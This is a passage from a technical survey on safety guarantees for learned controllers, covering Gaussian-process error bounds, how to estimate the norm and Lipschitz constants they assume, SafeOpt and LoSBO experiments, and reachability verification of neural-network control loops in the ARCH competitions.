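| Direct solution of the full problem | uniform | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
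| Scharnhorst and colleagues | uniform | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Reed and colleagues | uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |
| Lahr and colleagues, 100 search steps | ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Lahr and colleagues, 100 search steps | uniform | 0.23 | 0.76 s | 0.37 | 1.1 s |

With 100 points, the search over ν reached the optimum on average. With 1,000 points it did not reach it in 100 steps, because more than 95% of the best $\nu_i$ were infinite, which means that the narrowest bound ignores the corresponding measurements. Its bound was still narrower on average than any based on the uniform limit. Given only a uniform limit, Scharnhorst and colleagues' method was faster at 100 points and gave narrower bounds at both 100 and 1,000. Reed and colleagues' formula was by far the fastest at 1,000 points but removed less than a third of the avoidable width. At its worst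 angle with 100 points it scored 2.09, so its bound was wider than the one that uses no data.

A quadrotor's controller may have a few milliseconds per step, which is too short to run any of the accurate methods from scratch. But because every ν gives a valid bound, the controller could stop the search at any moment. Lahr and colleagues propose optimizing ν together with the control inputs, so that the bound becomes tight only where the plan needs it, but they do not test this in a controller. They also drew the unknown function so that its norm exactly equalled the assumed limit $B$, which is about as favourable as a valid $B$ can be.

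### Hard limits against probabilities

Teutsch and colleagues call deterministic bounds overly conservative. Lahr and colleagues object that probabilistic bounds rest on strong assumptions about the noise, and each criticism is right for some sensors.

Suppose the engineer runs 100 tests at one temperature, with errors of at most 0.5 m/s². A deterministic bound keeps every value that lies within 0.5 of all 100 readings. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, some readings come very close to each extreme, and the bound is usually about ±0.01. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, they rarely go beyond 0.3, and the bound is still about ±0.25.

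A probabilistic bound uses the average of the readings. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the limit of 0.5 alone gives ±0.16 with 99% probability in both cases. If she also knows that the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound narrows to ±0.033. The deterministic bound is therefore much narrower when the errors are evenly spread, but much wider than this second probabilistic bound when they are bell-shaped.

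Suppose the accelerometer always reads 0.3 too high. The average is then off by 0.3, and more tests only narrow the probabilistic bound around the wrong value. The deterministic bound still holds, as long as the total error stays below 0.5. It also holds when gusts affect many tests in the same way, or when the engineer chooses each test after looking at the earlier results. She can also discard measurements to save computing time. Lahr and colleagues point out that this isn't possible with the usual probabilistic bounds, whose proofs cover only data sets that grow.

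A deterministic bound assumes a limit on the size of the noise or disturbance, so a single reading beyond that limit can invalidate it, and Gaussian noise has no limit. Setting the limit very high to be safe makes the bound wide. A probabilistic bound already allows for rare large errors and is usually the better choice for a well-calibrated sensor with independent noise. The deterministic bound is more credible for disturbances such as wind, because their size is easier to limit than their pattern is to describe.

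### How much of the caution is unavoidable

For bounded noise, the error bound from Lahr and colleagues cannot be tightened at any single input, because permitted functions come arbitrarily close to it. Analysis of a multi-step plan is still conservative when it assumes a new worst-case error at every step.

Under random noise, the term $B$ is also unavoidable at inputs far from all data. The function $B\,k(\cdot,x)/\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ has norm $B$ and reaches the limit $B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ at $x$, and measurements far from $x$ cannot rule it out. An engineer who can justify only $B=5$ when the true norm is 1 gets a bound five times as wide as necessary at such inputs.

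The required size of the noise part is harder to determine, because it depends on whether the engineer fixes all test inputs beforehand. If she does, the noise averages out predictably, and a factor of $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ is enough at any single input, or 3.3 for a δ of 0.01. If she instead repeats tests at one temperature until the average looks good, the average is biased, although the noise in each test is not. A bound that holds under such choices has to be wider. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound does hold, and the square root in his factor is 7.0 for 20 units of information and 11.6 for 62.

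Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem: Tight Online Confidence Intervals for RKHS Elements*, asked whether this growth with the information is necessary or only a weakness of the proofs. Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proved that the known bound cannot be improved in general for a continuous-time version of the problem, and his experiments suggest the same for separate measurements. The result concerns the worst way of choosing inputs, so a narrower bound may hold for the data a particular controller collects, but relying on one requires analysing how that controller chooses its inputs.

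Unlike Abbasi-Yadkori, Teutsch and colleagues treat the measured inputs as fixed quantities that do not depend on the noise. Part of their improvement comes from no longer adding a noise allowance in unexplored regions, which requires no extra assumption. But their slowly growing noise factor relies on the inputs being fixed. This assumption holds for an engineer who follows a test plan written in advance, but not for a safe-exploration algorithm that picks each new state based on earlier noisy results. Such an algorithm needs either the wider bound or a hard limit on the noise.

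## 2019 to 2026: estimating the constants that the guarantees assume

The error bounds became narrower, but they still depend on constants that an engineer cannot read off her measurements. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) prove safety for a controller that starts with no measurements and no backup controller in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*. Like Teutsch and colleagues, they assume that the kernel, the limit $B$ on the RKHS norm and the noise level are known. They also need a limit on how fast the state can change.

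The noise level is the easiest of these constants to check, because the engineer can repeat one test many times and measure the scatter. The norm limit, the kernel's length scale and any Lipschitz constant are harder to check because they describe how the function behaves between tests. The analysis certifies little if she chooses them generously, but the proof no longer applies to her car if she chooses them too tightly.

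### A limit that data cannot confirm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that would turn an engineer's knowledge into a value for $B$ outside trivial cases. One description, for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, splits the function into frequencies and penalizes the high ones. This explains why rough functions have large norms, but an engineer doesn't know the frequencies of an error she hasn't yet measured.

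The norm also depends heavily on the kernel's length scale $\ell$, the distance over which the kernel treats values as related ($\ell^2$ is the η of the squared-exponential formula). Suppose the car's brakes lose $3\exp(-T^2/50)$ m/s² at a road temperature of $T$ °C, so the loss is 3 m/s² at freezing point and almost nothing 15 degrees away. For a kernel with $\lambda=1$, the norm of this dip is:

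| Length scale | RKHS norm of the dip |
|---|---|
| 1 °C | 5.7 |
| 2.5 °C | 3.7 |
| 5 °C | 3.0 |
| 7 °C | 5.7 |
| 7.1 °C or more | infinite |

With a length scale of 7.1 °C, the dip no longer belongs to the kernel's function space, so no $B$ is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues point out that choosing the right family of kernels is therefore not enough, because the wrong length scale can still exclude the true function.

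Measurements do give a lower limit on the norm. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains, the smallest-norm function that passes through all the data cannot have a larger norm than the true function. But this limit can be far below the true norm. Suppose the engineer makes two exact tests, at −15 °C and 15 °C, and measures a loss of about 0.03 m/s² in each. With a length scale of 5 °C, the smallest-norm function that fits these readings has a norm of 0.05, while the true norm is 3. More tests can only raise the lower limit, so to get an upper limit she has to assume something about the temperatures she did not test.

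### What a wrong value does

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of wrong constants on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published in 2015 for tuning a machine by trial. Each input $x$ is a setting, such as a controller gain, and $f(x)$ is the resulting performance. A setting is safe if $f(x)\ge h$ for a given threshold $h$. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe. It tries another only if the GP's lower bound, which a known Lipschitz constant extends to neighbouring settings, stays above $h$. Safety depends on the same product $\beta\sigma$ as in learned dynamics, although SafeOpt makes no multi-step predictions.

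Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation they knew of had replaced the provable β with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. To see how often β = 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, a function left the band $\mu\pm2\sigma$ at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, because the bound failed in most data sets for some functions and in hardly any for others.

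This test was severe in one respect, because it checked the bound on inputs from −2 to 2 although, by their description, the measured inputs lay between 0 and 1. Far from the data, the bound with β = 2 is about ±2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. If the function goes outside ±2 there, it violates the bound regardless of the noise.

They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run and a permitted failure probability of 1%. The true norm was again 10. Final performance is the margin above $h$ at the algorithm's chosen setting, divided by the best possible margin.

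| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| $B=10$ (true) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| $B=20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The guarantee has to hold for each function separately. With $B=2.5$, the violation rate for the worst function was 13 times the permitted 1%. The average rate was below 1%, so reporting only averages would have hidden this violation.

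Setting $B$ to the true norm prevented every violation, but in almost a third of the runs the algorithm could not begin to explore. Doubling $B$ for safety more than doubled that share. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot simply pick a very conservative value, because they cannot tell which values are conservative.

### A limit on the slope instead

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), drops the norm from the safety check. If a trial at $x$ gives the measurement $y$, the algorithm may try any setting $x'$ with

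$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h,$$

where $E$ limits the measurement error, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ and $d$ is the distance between the settings. The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so $f(x')\ge h$. If $E$ and $L$ are valid, this holds with certainty. The GP still decides which of the permitted settings to try next, but a bad β or a bad kernel can now only slow the search down.

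In the same experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached the best final performance, 90.9%. However, the experimenters computed $L$ from the true function, by taking its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody tuning a real machine can do. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it could reach, and they suspect that it gets stuck on some functions.

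The engineer faces the same dilemma when she chooses a Lipschitz constant, but in units that she understands. The dip in her car's braking changes by at most 0.364 m/s² per degree. A test at 10 °C measures 7.6 m/s², and her accelerometer is accurate to within 0.5. If she assumes a slope of at most 0.37, she can certify 3.4 m/s² at freezing point, where the brakes deliver 5. If she assumes 0.1, she gets a false guarantee of 6.1. She can ask a tyre manufacturer whether grip could change by more than 0.1 m/s² per degree, but no one can tell her whether the norm exceeds 3.

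*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests taking the Lipschitz constant $L$ from physics or detailed simulations. It also describes ongoing work on a car's tracking controller and on problems with several safety constraints. The 2024 paper rejects estimating $L$ from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe.

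### Estimating the slope of the model's error

That objection has less force when the engineer can collect data safely beforehand, for example near hover or around an expert's demonstrations. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, start from such data and ask where a neural network trained on them deserves trust. Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $g$ the network. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the difference $f-g$, the network's error anywhere in a region is at most

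$$\epsilon = L\,b+e,$$

where $e$ is the largest error on the training points in the region and $b$ is the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point. In their one-dimensional illustration, $L$ is 0.19, $b$ is 0.36 and $e$ is 0.12, so ε is 0.19. The trusted domain is the union of balls around the training points, without those points where the network fits badly.

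To estimate $L$, Knuth and colleagues draw many pairs of points from the domain, compute the slope of the error between the points in each pair and keep the largest slope. They repeat this with fresh pairs to get a sample of largest slopes. The true constant is the upper limit of these slopes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes how such largest values are distributed below their limit. If they follow a reverse Weibull distribution, the limit is one of its parameters, and fitting the distribution gives an estimate with a standard error. For a probability ρ of 0.975, they add 1.96 standard errors to the estimate, which gives 0.205 + 0.011 for their quadrotor.

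The plan's safety depends on three such constants, one for the error $f-g$ and one for each of the network's two parts, which give the motion without control and the effect of the control. The proof fails if any of the three estimates is too low. Each is high enough with probability $\rho$, so if their samples are independent, all three are high enough with probability $\rho^3$, which is 0.927 at $\rho = 0.975$. Without independence, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, so all three are high enough with probability at least 0.925.

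The planner keeps every step inside the trusted domain with a margin of ε. It also requires that, after each step, there is a correction that the network predicts would return the system to the plan in one step. The true state then stays within ε of the plan throughout, so errors do not compound as they do in SafeMPC. The method works only for systems with at least as many control inputs as state variables.

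Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with one that used the same network but ignored the trusted domain. The table gives the largest distance from the plan in any simulated run.

| System | Runs | Guaranteed limit ε | Planner that stays in the domain | Planner that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, six variables | 100 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
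| Robot arm, seven joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The first limit is nearly exact, while the quadrotor's is more than ten times the largest error that occurred.

The value of 0.927 is less reliable than it looks. Extreme value theory describes the largest slope only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per sample. Knuth and colleagues test whether their slopes fit the reverse Weibull distribution, but passing that test shows only that the data are consistent with it. The quadrotor has six state variables and six inputs, so a million samples spread evenly over these 12 dimensions amount to about three per axis, and a narrow spike in the error could easily lie between them. The method also assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic, since two different outcomes from the same state and input would make the slope infinite.

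### Learning the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues kept the norm, but their algorithm *PACSBO* (2024) replaces the assumed $B$ in SafeOpt with an estimate that it updates from the measurements. It also bounds the norm only in the region of interest, so it doesn't need one worst-case value for the whole range. The algorithm worked in numerical tests and in a hardware experiment, but Tokmak and colleagues left a proof of its safety to future work.

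Their successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), adds a statistical guarantee. A recurrent neural network proposes a norm limit from the data, and the method compares it with the norms of $m$ randomly generated functions from the kernel's space. In the simplest case, the proposal exceeds all of these norms and is no larger than the previous limit, and the method accepts it. The number of random functions has to satisfy

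$$(1-p)^{m-1}\big(1+p\,(m-1)\big)\le\kappa .$$

Then, with confidence $1-\kappa$, at most a fraction $p$ of all functions generated this way have a norm above the accepted limit. About 660 functions are enough to set both $p$ and $\kappa$ to 1%. If a later proposal is larger than an earlier limit, the method keeps the earlier one, on the grounds that a valid limit stays valid.

This guarantee is about the random functions. It applies to the engineer's brakes only if their error is typical of what the generator produces. If the generator rarely makes narrow dips, the 660 functions provide no evidence about narrow dips in the brakes' error. An assumption about a distribution has replaced the assumption about $B$. That may still be an improvement, because the engineer can plot the random functions and judge whether they look like braking curves, which she couldn't do with a single number.

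The 2026 paper on superconvergence infers the norm, or an upper limit on it, from how fast the approximation error shrinks as points are added. Earlier heuristics extrapolated the smallest norm that explains the data, which rises towards the true norm as data accumulate. The new method uses much more of the information in the data than a single lower limit does. But it still depends on the observed rate continuing beyond the last measurement, and a dip that falls between all the points does not affect the rate until a measurement hits it.

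### An unknown length scale

Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the measured data most probable under the GP. With few data, very different length scales explain the measurements almost equally well, and the chosen one may be much too long, which makes the error band too narrow away from the data. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* derives a probabilistic Lipschitz constant from the kernel, so the user does not have to supply one, but the problem remains because the constant depends on the length scale.

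Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, use a range of length scales instead of a single one. They start from a prior distribution over the length scales, update it with the data and pick a lower end $\ell'$ and an upper end $\ell''$ that enclose the true value with probability $1-\delta$. The error band then uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale $\ell'$, multiplied by

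$$a\left(\beta+\frac{2\|\mathbf y\|_2}{s}\right),\qquad a=\sqrt{\prod_i \ell_i''/\ell_i'} ,$$

where the product runs over all input variables and β is the largest factor needed for any length scale in the range. If the ordinary bound holds with probability $1-\rho$ for each length scale, the new one holds with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$. With both risks at 5%, that is about 90%.

The second term in the bracket accounts for how much the predictions differ between length scales, and it can be very large. Suppose the engineer has 100 tests with corrections of about 1 m/s² and a noise level of 0.1, and a single length scale between 2.5 and 10 °C. Then $a$ is 2, the second term is 200, and with β at 3 the whole factor is 406. Capone and colleagues let her replace the 200 with a smaller number if she checks that the predictions hardly differ, but they concede that the factor in their theorem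 takes very high values.

In their experiments, they therefore multiplied σ by √2 for every method (a scaling factor of 2 in their notation). So the experiments test the use of the shortest plausible length scale but not the theorem. Using that length scale reduced the share of new measurements that fell outside the band. On data from a robot arm with 21 inputs, the share was 98% for the ordinary GP and 8% for the new method after 850 training points, and 97% and 1% after 10,000. On a data set of Boston house prices, the new method's share rose from 19% with 50 points to 35% with 450, still below the ordinary GP's 48%. Some of these misses are due to measurement noise, because the test compares the band with noisy measurements.

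The theorem also assumes that the true function is drawn at random from a GP whose length scale is drawn from the prior. Capone and colleagues say that no direct counterpart exists for a fixed function with a bounded norm. The 2025 paper on bandit exploration returns to that fixed-function setting. It acknowledges that its norm assumption depends on choosing the right kernel and cites the earlier method as one way to guard against a wrong choice.

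### Networks that disagree

Engineers can also replace the GP and its kernel with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and the spread between them is used as σ. Ensembles can handle far more data than GPs and need no norm limit, but no theorem bounds the error for a given spread.

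Recalibration estimates the missing factor from held-back measurements. The engineer counts how many of them fall within two spreads of the prediction. If only 70% do, and it takes five spreads to capture 95%, she multiplies every spread by 2.5. The band of two rescaled spreads then contains 95% of the held-back measurements.

Coverage on held-back data is an average over past data, so it doesn't establish a uniform bound, which must hold for every input. Suppose that of 1,000 held-back braking tests, 950 took place on dry road and 50 on wet road. A band that contains all the dry results and none of the wet ones scores 95%, but a driver who meets rain is outside the band at every step. More held-back data with the same mixture would confirm the 95% without fixing the failure on wet road.

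The claim becomes weaker still when the controller visits new states. Networks trained on the same data can agree closely and all be wrong in states the data did not cover, and the factor of 2.5 comes from states the data did cover. Planning adds another bias, because a planner looks for actions with good predicted results and finds them most easily where the model is too optimistic. Knuth and colleagues suspected this bias in the planner that ignored the trusted domain, which found plans for the robot arm about nine times faster than their own planner did. On their two-variable system, the largest deviation from that planner's plan in each run averaged 8.7. They used a single network rather than several, but all its training data came from one L-shaped region, and testing on held-back points from that region would not have revealed errors outside it.

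The engineer can recalibrate as new measurements arrive, but this corrects the error band only after the system has reached the new state. Conformal prediction turns a count of errors on held-out data into a formal guarantee, but in its basic form the guarantee covers only new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. To protect against unfamiliar states, she has to keep the system near its data or assume a limit on how fast the error can grow away from them.

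### The case for β = 2

Many researchers know this and still use a fixed factor, and their best argument is that it works. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge reported successes with SafeOpt on robots, and Capone and colleagues observe that most GP-based safety algorithms have performed satisfactorily even when the error bound did not strictly hold. With β = 2 in the SafeOpt experiments, 2% of runs got stuck, compared with 30% for the provable factor, and 96% had no violation. Slack elsewhere in an analysis, as in SafeMPC's ellipsoids, can also make up for a band that is slightly too narrow. Where a crash only means repeating a trial, a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for a better controller.

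Fiedler and colleagues accept the last point and recommend algorithms designed for tolerable crashes in such cases. Their reply concerns machines that must not fail even once. Nobody can tune β by trial on such a machine, because a bad value would only be revealed by an accident. Borrowing a value from an earlier project assumes that the new machine's error is no more complex, relative to the kernel, than the old one's, which is again an assumption about the norm, but an unquantified one. A low average failure rate also offers little reassurance when failures concentrate on particular functions, because the engineer doesn't know whether her machine is one of the many that never violate the limit or the one that does so in 29% of runs.

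This reply seems right for any system sold as proven safe. It is weaker as an objection to research prototypes, whose designers mostly want to know whether a method works. The SafeOpt experiments also suggest that the heuristic is better used to choose among safe settings than to decide which settings are safe. LoSBO also ran with β = 2, but used it only to choose among settings that had already passed a safety check based on the slope limit.

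## 2019 to 2026: tighter reachable sets for systems with neural networks

Even with the right constants and a narrow error bound, an engineer still has to compute which states the system can reach, and a coarse computation can cancel the benefit of the narrow bound. Neural networks make this computation harder because they apply hundreds of nonlinear functions between the sensor reading and the output. Since 2019, developers of verification programs have compared their results on such systems in a yearly competition. The competition supplies exact equations of motion, so any conservativeness in the results comes from the computation.

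### A network in the loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes one of the competition's problems, a cruise control for a car that follows another. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the car's speed, its distance and speed relative to the car ahead, the set speed and the desired time gap. It outputs an acceleration command, which stays fixed until the next reading. The two cars are the plant, the physical part of the control loop. The gap starts between 79 and 100 m, and each car's initial speed is known to within 0.2 m/s. The car ahead then slows suddenly. A tool has to prove that for five seconds the gap never falls below $10+1.4v$ metres, where $v$ is the following car's speed.

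Most tools alternate between two computations, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in *POLAR-Express*. The first finds a set containing every output the network could produce from the current set of states. The second finds a set containing every state the plant can reach before the next reading, with those outputs as its inputs. The cruise control needs 50 such rounds, each starting from the set that the previous one produced.

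The same methods work when the dynamics model is a network. If a network $F$ predicts the next state and a network $N$ computes the input, the loop is $x_{k+1}=F(x_k,N(x_k))$. The right-hand side is one larger network, so a tool can enclose its outputs. To cover the real machine as well as the model, the tool has to enlarge every set by a bound on $F$'s error.

### Why tools do not compute the exact set

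Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the network is linear for each combination of active and inactive units. Sixty units have about $10^{18}$ combinations, although many may never occur.

Sasaki and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. Verification is this hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one has to find true or false values for some variables so that every clause in a list holds. For a clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. For inputs between 0 and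 1, the expression $\mathrm{relu}(a)-\mathrm{relu}(2a-1)$ is zero only if $a$ is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input in this range makes all these terms zero, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include 100 networks built from such puzzles, with known answers, to test verifiers for errors.

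NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many practical networks are easier. But Wang and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear plant dynamics in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. The tools therefore compute over-approximations.

### The dependency problem

Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which is always 0, for some $x$ between −1 and 1. Bounding the two units separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for each, and therefore a range of −1 to 1 for their difference. This looseness, called the dependency problem, arises because the analysis treats two quantities as independent although both depend on the same input. It also affects real networks, which contain many units with similar inputs whose outputs partly cancel.

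A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines:

$$\frac{x}{2}\ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(x)\ \le\ \frac{x+1}{2}.$$

The tool finds the largest possible difference by subtracting the lower line from the upper one. The terms in $x$ cancel, leaving 0.5. The smallest difference is −0.5 by the same argument, so the interval is half as wide as before.

The lower line can be any line $ax$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1, because all such lines lie on or below the ReLU. The resulting bound on the difference is $\pm(\tfrac12+|\tfrac12-a|)$, so with a slope of 0 or 1 the linear relaxation is no better than plain intervals. The best slopes for a large network are not obvious, and the α-CROWN method searches for them by gradient ascent.

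The tool can also split the range of $x$ at 0. Both units output exactly 0 when $x$ is between −1 and 0, and exactly $x$ when it is between 0 and 1. Their difference is therefore 0 in each half, and no error remains. But the tool has to do two computations, and a network with many inputs may need many more.

### Ways to describe a set

Describing a set of states with an interval for each variable takes the least memory and computation. Each interval is two numbers, and the tool can pass the intervals through a network almost as fast as a single state. However, they do not record any relation between variables.

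Zonotopes record linear relations between variables. When a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, a tool can replace its output with $\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14$ plus an error of at most $\tfrac14$. The part that depends on $x$ uses the same generators as $x$ itself, so it can cancel later, as in the linear relaxation above. The error adds a new generator for each unit whose input might be positive or negative, so the description grows as the set passes through the network.

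A polynomial zonotope also allows products of the generators' coefficients, so it can have curved edges and need not be convex. If one variable is the square of another, the possible pairs lie on a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can describe this curve exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope must also contain the area between the parabola's arms. The extra terms require more memory and time, but many operations on polynomial zonotopes still take polynomial time, which is why the tool CORA uses them.

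Taylor models go further by describing each quantity as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. A Taylor model therefore encloses the present states and also records approximately which present state each initial state leads to. POLAR-Express, a tool by Wang and colleagues, passes Taylor models through a network layer by layer. For a ReLU it uses a polynomial $p$ that lies on or above the function. The gap between them is widest at zero, where it equals $p(0)$, so the tool shifts $p$ down by half that amount and sets the remainder to $\pm p(0)/2$. For inputs from −1 to 1, the degree 2 polynomial $p$ is $(x+1)^2/4$, and the remainder is $\pm\tfrac18$. The bound on the difference of the two ReLUs then shrinks to ±0.25, or to ±0.19 with degree 4.

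The drawback is that the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of initial state variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has 10 coefficients for two variables and 455 for twelve, and the tool needs such a polynomial for every neuron.

CROWN, a method for linear bound propagation, bounds each network output with only two linear functions of the network's input, one above and one below. It works backwards from the output through each layer, replacing every ReLU with a line that bounds it from above or below, whichever keeps the overall bound valid, until only the network's input remains. Because these steps are mostly matrix multiplications, they run well on graphics cards and scale to very large networks. The bounds are less accurate where the network's output curves strongly over the input region.

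### Joining the network to the plant

The dependency problem does the most damage where the network meets the plant, because the input depends on the state. Take a plant with one state variable that follows $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, and a network that computes

$$u=-\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)\big).$$

The bracket always equals $x$, so $u=-x/2$ and every step halves the distance from zero. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

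A tool that passes on only the range of the network's output computes that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It must then allow for $x=1$ with $u=0.5$, a pair the controller never produces, so its interval for the next state $x+u$ runs from −1.5 to 1.5. With linear bounds, the tool computes that $u$ is within 0.25 of $-x/2$. The next state is then within 0.25 of $x/2$, so the interval runs only from −0.75 to 0.75.

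If the tool starts again from the new interval at each step, the half-widths are:

| Description of the network's output | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Polynomials of degree 2 | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| Split at zero, exact | 0.5 | 0.001 |

With ranges alone, a stable system seems unstable. The linear bound gives a better result because it limits which inputs can occur with which states. It is nevertheless looser on $u$ itself, allowing values up to 0.75, while the range stops at 0.5. A tool that ranks network bounds only by output width can therefore pick the wrong one for a closed loop.

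Wang and colleagues divide the existing tools into two groups. The first encloses the range of the states and inputs at each step. The second, which includes POLAR-Express, encloses the function from initial states to present states. Tools in the second group are usually slower but more accurate on nonlinear plants, large initial sets and long horizons. For a baseline of the first kind, they fed the output range from α,β-CROWN, a strong verifier for networks alone, into Flow\*, an established program that computes reachable sets with Taylor models. Although both components are good at their own tasks, the combination settled only 2 of the 30 cases in the comparison, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. POLAR-Express's developers ran the comparison themselves and tuned the other tools' settings, so outside users might have got somewhat different results.

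The α,β-CROWN team has since built CROWN-Reach, a tool for closed loops. It also uses Flow\* for the plant, but it inserts CROWN's linear functions into the Taylor models instead of reducing them to a range. In the 2023 comparison, the simple combination gave an inconclusive result on a cruise control after 1,806 seconds. In 2026, CROWN-Reach proved the competition's cruise control safe in 2.9 seconds. The computers and possibly some details of the problem differed, but a faster computer alone would not have made the inconclusive set tight enough for a proof.

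Taylor models still leave some excess because the tool handles their remainders as intervals, which the wrapping effect enlarges as they pass from layer to layer. POLAR-Express therefore keeps a remainder as the original box together with the matrices applied to it, and computes the final box only at the end. This makes the computing time grow with the square of the number of layers instead of linearly.

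### Seven tools and a quadrotor

The hardest problem in the 2023 comparison was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. Wang and colleagues report what happened to each tool:

| Tool | Result on the 12-variable quadrotor |
|---|---|
| NNV | Failed after one control step |
| Verisig 2.0 | Failed within the first control step, after almost five hours |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | Failed after three control steps |
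| JuliaReach | Sets exploded after 25 control steps |
| RINO | Stopped because of a division by zero |
| CORA | Computed sets that did not contain simulated flights |
| POLAR-Express | Finished the proof in about nine minutes |

Unlike an exploding set, which is sound but useless, CORA's sets were unsound. Wang and colleagues could detect the error only because they had simulations to compare with. Such a comparison cannot show that a set is unsound if the set happens to contain every simulated run.

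### The competition from 2019 to 2026

The competition is part of the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its first round on neural-network control had five problems and three tools: NNV, Sherlock and Verisig (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). By 2025 there were 12 problems and five tools (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). In 2026 the organizers used the same 12 problems, and all of those tools except NNV returned.

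CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant. immrax builds a larger system in which a single simulated trajectory gives the bounds of the reachable set. All four tools ran on the same server. In the table, "proof" means the tool proved that the requirement holds from every initial state, "violation" means it found a run that breaks the requirement, and "open" means it could show neither. A dash means the tool's developers reported no result. Widths are in the units of each problem.

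| Problem (state variables) | Width of initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 20 and 1 in position, 0.2 in speed | proof, 3.2 s | proof, 2.9 s | proof, 0.12 s | proof, 0.49 s |
| Cart with rotating weight (4), stay in bounds | 0.1 in each | proof, 9.0 s | proof, 2.9 s | – | proof, 66 s |
| Same cart, reach target, two controllers | 0.02 to 0.03 in each | proofs, 2.4 and 4.7 s | proofs, 5.9 and 7.1 s | proofs, 0.04 s each | proofs, 0.12 and 0.15 s |
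| Unicycle model of a car (4) | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in the rest | proof, 8.0 s | proof, 10.5 s | – | proof, 7.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (3) | 4 in altitude, four climb rates | 3 proofs, 5 violations | 3 proofs, 5 violations | – | 2 proofs, 2 violations |
| Single pendulum (2) | 0.175 and 0.2 | proof, 4.1 s | proof, 0.65 s | violation, 0.03 s | proof, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum (4), less robust controller | 0.3 in each | open | proof, 67 s | – | proof, 825 s |
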